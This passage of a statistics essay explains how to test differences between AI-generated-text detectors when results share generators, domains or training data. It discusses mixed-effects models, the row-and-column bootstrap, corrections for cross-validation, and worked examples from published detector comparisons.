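Statistical software can fit the same model directly as a mixed-effects regression. This regression has fixed effects, such as the mean difference μ, and random effects, which it treats as draws from a distribution. For a complete table like this one, the usual fitting method gives the same variances as the arithmetic above.

Regression is more useful when the table is incomplete, because it can weight each cell appropriately instead of discarding a whole row. It can also include a random effect for each model family, or use individual texts and add random effects for their prompts.

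With few generators, the p-value can depend noticeably on which distribution the test uses. Some programs divide the mean difference by its standard error and use a normal distribution, which gives p = 0.21 here. A test that accounts for estimating the variance from only four generators again uses a t-distribution with about three degrees of freedom, which gives p = 0.30. The model also assumes that the generator effects are roughly normal. G4 makes that doubtful, but four values are too few to check the shape of a distribution.

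The fitted generator variance is sometimes exactly zero. With few generators, this is weak evidence that the pairs are independent, so the evaluator should still report the test on generator means.

### Resampling generators and domains

A bootstrap does not assume a normal distribution, but resampling the twelve pairs one by one would break up the groups and give a standard error of 0.009, half the correct size. The error can be much worse in large tables. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) shows that in the Netflix data, with more than 100 million film ratings, resampling single ratings would understate the variance due to films by a factor of about 56,000.

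Owen's alternative is to resample the rows and the columns separately:

1. Draw four generators at random from the four, with replacement.
2. Draw three domains from the three in the same way.
3. Take every combination of the drawn generators and domains. If G4 comes up twice and reviews three times, the difference for G4's reviews counts six times, following the rule that *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) gives for participants and test items.
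4. Calculate the mean difference, and repeat many times.

Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap can be exactly right for data of this kind. Resampling rows and columns is the next best option. Owen and Eckles (2011) report in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* that this method tends to overstate the variance slightly, which is safer than understating it.

That reassurance applies to tables with many rows and columns. The invented table is small enough to list all 6,912 equally likely resamples, and only 219 of them show A tied with or behind B. Doubling that share gives a two-sided p-value of 0.063, against 0.30 from the t-test. The standard deviation of the resampled means, 0.016, is too small, partly because resampling four generators reproduces on average only three quarters of the variance between them. The bootstrap also ignores the uncertainty in estimating that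 variance from only four values. Its 95% interval runs from roughly zero to 0.06, while the t-test's includes a lead of more than 0.03 for B.

With four generators, the t-test on generator means is the better choice. With twenty or more, I would trust the bootstrap, which also works for F1 and medians. An evaluator can include the sampling error of the texts by also resampling prompts within each bootstrap round.

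### A sample of generators or a fixed list

All these methods treat the generators as a sample from a larger population, but neither G1 to G4 nor the generators in any real benchmark were drawn at random. Researchers pick models that are popular, cheap or still available.

One can therefore treat the generators as a fixed list, so that the only uncertainty is which texts ended up in the test. With 500 texts per class and the correlation assumed earlier, the standard error of A's mean lead over the twelve pairs is about 0.003, and its p-value is far below 0.0001. It is then practically certain that A has the higher mean AUC on these four generators in these three domains. The p-values of 0.02 to 0.04 from the twelve pairs fit neither reading, because their calculation treats the pairs as a sample but ignores that they combine the same four generators with the same three domains.

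A fixed list of generators makes sense when it covers the ones the user will encounter. A company that allows its staff to use only four models doesn't need to know how well detectors work on a fifth. A fixed list also avoids the assumption that current generators represent future ones, which is hard to defend because next year's may differ in ways that no sample of current models can capture. Release dates explained little of the variation in miss rates among the model versions that Nakajima and Mizuno tested.

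The reason to treat generators as a sample is that most readers want to know about models outside the list. The claim "our detector is better" is seldom meant to cover only four models that will soon be withdrawn. Owen describes the random-effects model as a "superpopulation" model, in which the observed data are a sample from something larger. The population is imaginary, but assuming it at least forces the evaluator to ask how much the result varies from one generator to the next. If it varies a lot, the claim about new generators should be weak, which an analysis of a fixed list can't show.

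The choice also makes a large difference in real results. Yuan and colleagues resampled prompts, kept the 15 models fixed, and found a small but highly significant disadvantage when models judged their own texts. However, the differences for individual models range from about −7 to +7 points, and a t-test that treats the 15 models as a sample gives p of about 0.35. The average disadvantage is well established for these models, but it doesn't justify predicting that another model would have one.

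If the generators are a sample, closely related ones don't count in full. *Who Writes What* uses twelve generators, which sounds like plenty, but *Who Writes What* lists seven sizes of Qwen2.5, four Llama models and one Mistral model. Suppose the difference between two detectors had a correlation of 0.8 between models of the same family and none between families. The plain average over the twelve would then be about as precise as an average over 2.6 unrelated generators. (All the essays also answer one of two questions, about smoking in restaurants and part-time jobs, so they cover very little of what students write.)

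For most comparisons, it makes sense to treat the generators as a sample and the domains as fixed, because users usually know what kinds of writing they will check but not which models people will use. The t-test on the generator means does this. The evaluator can report the fixed-list result beside it, clearly labelled, with a separate result for each generator.

A user who expects a particular mix of generators in future can estimate A's mean lead for that mix. If a share s of machine texts will come from models like G4 and the rest from models like the other three, the expected lead is about 0.005 + 0.070s, or 0.012 when s is 10%. This is a forecast rather than a test, but it shows that the choice between A and B depends on the assumed value of s.

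### Overlapping training sets

Training data can create dependence as well as test data, most obviously in cross-validation. With ten folds, any two training sets share 80% of all the texts.

Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, gives a simple example of why this matters. A dataset contains a large cluster of examples from one class and a small cluster from the other. The evaluator splits it in half and does two runs, each training on one half and testing on the other. If the whole small cluster lands in one half, both runs go badly. One run misclassifies the small cluster because it never trained on it, and the other mistakes some of its test examples for members of that cluster. If the cluster is divided evenly, both runs go well. The two results are therefore correlated and provide less information than two independent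 results would.

In Dietterich's simulations, a paired t-test over ten folds found differences between equally good algorithms somewhat too often. A t-test over repeated random splits was far worse, and he advised never using it. He proposed splitting the data into two halves five times, so that the two training sets in each split share no examples, and basing the test on the variation within the splits.

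Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, kept the t-test and corrected its standard error. Suppose K results each have variance σ² and any two have correlation r. Their sample variance S² then averages only σ²(1 − r), because shared luck moves all the results together and leaves their spread alone. The variance of their mean is

σ² [r + (1 − r)/K]

Dividing one by the other shows that the correct variance of the mean is

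[1/K + r/(1 − r)] × S²

The ordinary t-test leaves out r/(1 − r). Nobody can read r off a single set of results, so Nadeau and Bengio approximated it by the share of the data used for testing. This turns r/(1 − r) into the ratio of test size to training size, and the corrected standard error is

SE = S × √(1/K + n_test/n_train)

For ten folds, the expression under the root rises from 1/10 to 1/10 + 1/9, which makes the standard error 1.45 times as large.

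Repeating the cross-validation makes the correction more important. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 50 differences that have a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.040. The ordinary t-test gives p = 0.000055, and the corrected one gives p = 0.091. More repetitions would push the ordinary p-value toward zero, but the corrected standard error cannot fall below a third of the standard deviation. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026) reports both p-values for its comparisons of brain-scan models, and the uncorrected ones go down to about 10⁻⁵⁶.

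The corrected test can miss real differences. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) applied the correction to three image classifiers and found that a single cross-validation run identified the better classifier far more often than the corrected test confirmed the difference.

### Ten folds and two datasets

The correction can repair only some of the problems in the comparison by Pudasaini and colleagues. They trained four classifiers on 30 measured features of each text, such as sentence length and readability. Their ten-fold tests used the dataset of the 2025 PAN competition, which contains essays, news and fiction. The support vector machine (SVM) and XGBoost nearly tied, and the other five comparisons all gave p below 0.0001.

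Those five results remain significant after the correction. A p-value of 0.0001 over ten folds corresponds to a t of about 6.6. Dividing that by 1.45 gives 4.5, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.0014 and is still significant after Holm's correction for six tests. So on new texts from the PAN dataset, the SVM and XGBoost almost certainly do better than the random forest, which in turn does better than logistic regression.

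The study also tested the classifiers on data from another competition, COLING 2025, and did the reverse, training them on COLING data and testing them on PAN. These are the F1 scores. The last row shows the score for flagging every text as machine-generated, calculated from the share of machine texts in each test set.

| Classifier | PAN to PAN | COLING to PAN | PAN to COLING |
|---|---|---|---|
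| SVM | 0.973 | 0.781 | 0.766 |
| XGBoost | 0.969 | 0.786 | 0.672 |
| Random forest | 0.958 | 0.800 | 0.749 |
| Logistic regression | 0.955 | 0.828 | 0.765 |
| Flagging everything | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.771 |

When the detectors are trained on COLING, their order on PAN reverses completely. XGBoost beats logistic regression by 0.020 in the ten-fold test (p < 0.0001), but trails it by 0.043 when trained on COLING and tested on PAN, and by 0.093 when trained on PAN and tested on COLING. All ten folds come from one dataset, so even with a correction for overlapping training sets, the ten-fold test isn't evidence of how the detectors compare on another dataset.

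The new order is not very reliable either. None of the classifiers trained on PAN does better on COLING than flagging every text, so their ranking there may depend mostly on where their thresholds happened to be set. AUCs would show whether the classifiers still rank texts usefully. The random forest trained on COLING has the same weakness on its own test data, where it flagged 74% of human texts.

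The folds shared quirks of the dataset as well as training texts. In the COLING data, the most influential feature was the number of paragraphs. The human texts that the random forest classified correctly had a median of 17 paragraphs, and the machine texts it classified correctly had a median of one. Every random fold of such a dataset contains the same quirk, so results are stable from fold to fold but no more likely to hold elsewhere. Pudasaini and colleagues took the small spread over the PAN folds as a sign of robust generalisation, but their tests on new data contradict this, and they conclude overall that benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to performance elsewhere.

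They also measured how many texts by three newer generators their best PAN and COLING classifiers missed.

| Generator | Machine texts | SVM trained on PAN | Random forest trained on COLING |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 761 | 23.3% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,049 | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 228 | 0.4% | 18.4% |

The mean miss rates are 8.1% and 8.4%. For GPT-5.2 alone, the difference of 20 points has a standard error of less than two points. Over the three generators, the mean difference of 0.3 points has a standard error of 11. This is the same situation as with A and B, except that here the large differences happen to cancel. With only GPT-5.2 or only Gemini in the test, the study would have had a clear and highly significant winner, and a different one each time. (The miss rates also favour a detector that flags too much, so the random forest's low ones are less impressive than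 they look.)

A further test used the Ghostbuster dataset, which contains news, student essays and a third set of texts. The SVM trained on PAN, which was the best classifier in the ten-fold test, had a mean F1 of 0.640. Flagging every text as AI-generated would score about 0.80, and a combination of all four classifiers scored 0.946. The other three classifiers probably did much better than the SVM on this dataset, since the combination could hardly have scored so well otherwise.

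### The correction for held-out generators

Leave-one-generator-out looks much like cross-validation with one fold for each generator. In the invented comparison, any two training sets share the human training texts and two of their three generators.

With four generators and a test-to-training ratio of 1/3, applying the formula mechanically multiplies the standard error by 1.53. For A and B, the standard error rises from 0.018 to 0.027, and p rises from 0.30 to 0.47.

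These numbers are only a rough guide. Nadeau and Bengio derived the correction for repeated random splits of one dataset, in which the same examples turn up in several test sets. It is an approximation even for ten-fold cross-validation, where the test sets don't overlap. Holding out a generator departs further from their setting, because the test texts come from a different source than the training texts. Geras and Sutton (2013), in *Multiple-Source Cross-Validation*, noted that researchers often held out whole sources but that nobody seemed to have analysed the procedure theoretically, and they proposed new variance estimates for it.

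What the procedure measures is also open to dispute. Afendras and Markatou (2016), in *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures*, give an example with three sources whose values average −μ, 0 and μ. The prediction for a held-out source is the average of the other two. When the middle source is held out, the other two cancel, and the expected squared error is 1.05 however far apart the sources are. Similarly, a generator whose style lies between those of the others may be easy to detect when it is held out, while an outlying one is hard. Afendras and Markatou regard this as a defect and prefer to train on one source at a time. I think the original procedure is better for detectors, because developers train on all the generators they have, but it makes each generator's result depend on which others are in the table.

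The right correction depends on the correlation r between the results for different held-out generators. With four generators, the standard error should be multiplied by 1.20 if r is 0.1, by 1.53 if r is 0.25, and by 0.80 if r is −0.1. The formula gives the factor of 1.53. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) points out that the ordinary t-test understates the variance whenever r is positive, but the correction can overstate it, as it does in one case the paper analyses. Adjusting the variance does not help if the mean is far from normally distributed, which is a real possibility when one of the four generators is an outlier.

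An evaluator should therefore report the ordinary t-test on the generator means and use the correction as a check. If both give the same answer, as they do for A and B, the exact size of r doesn't matter. If only the ordinary test is significant, the claim that one training method beats another is fragile. With eight or more generators, the evaluator can also check the result by training on half of them, testing on the other half, and then swapping, so that the two training sets share no generators.

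A comparison of two released detectors needs no correction for overlapping training sets, because it tests the same two programs on every generator. The results still share generators and domains, so the t-test on generator means is just as necessary.
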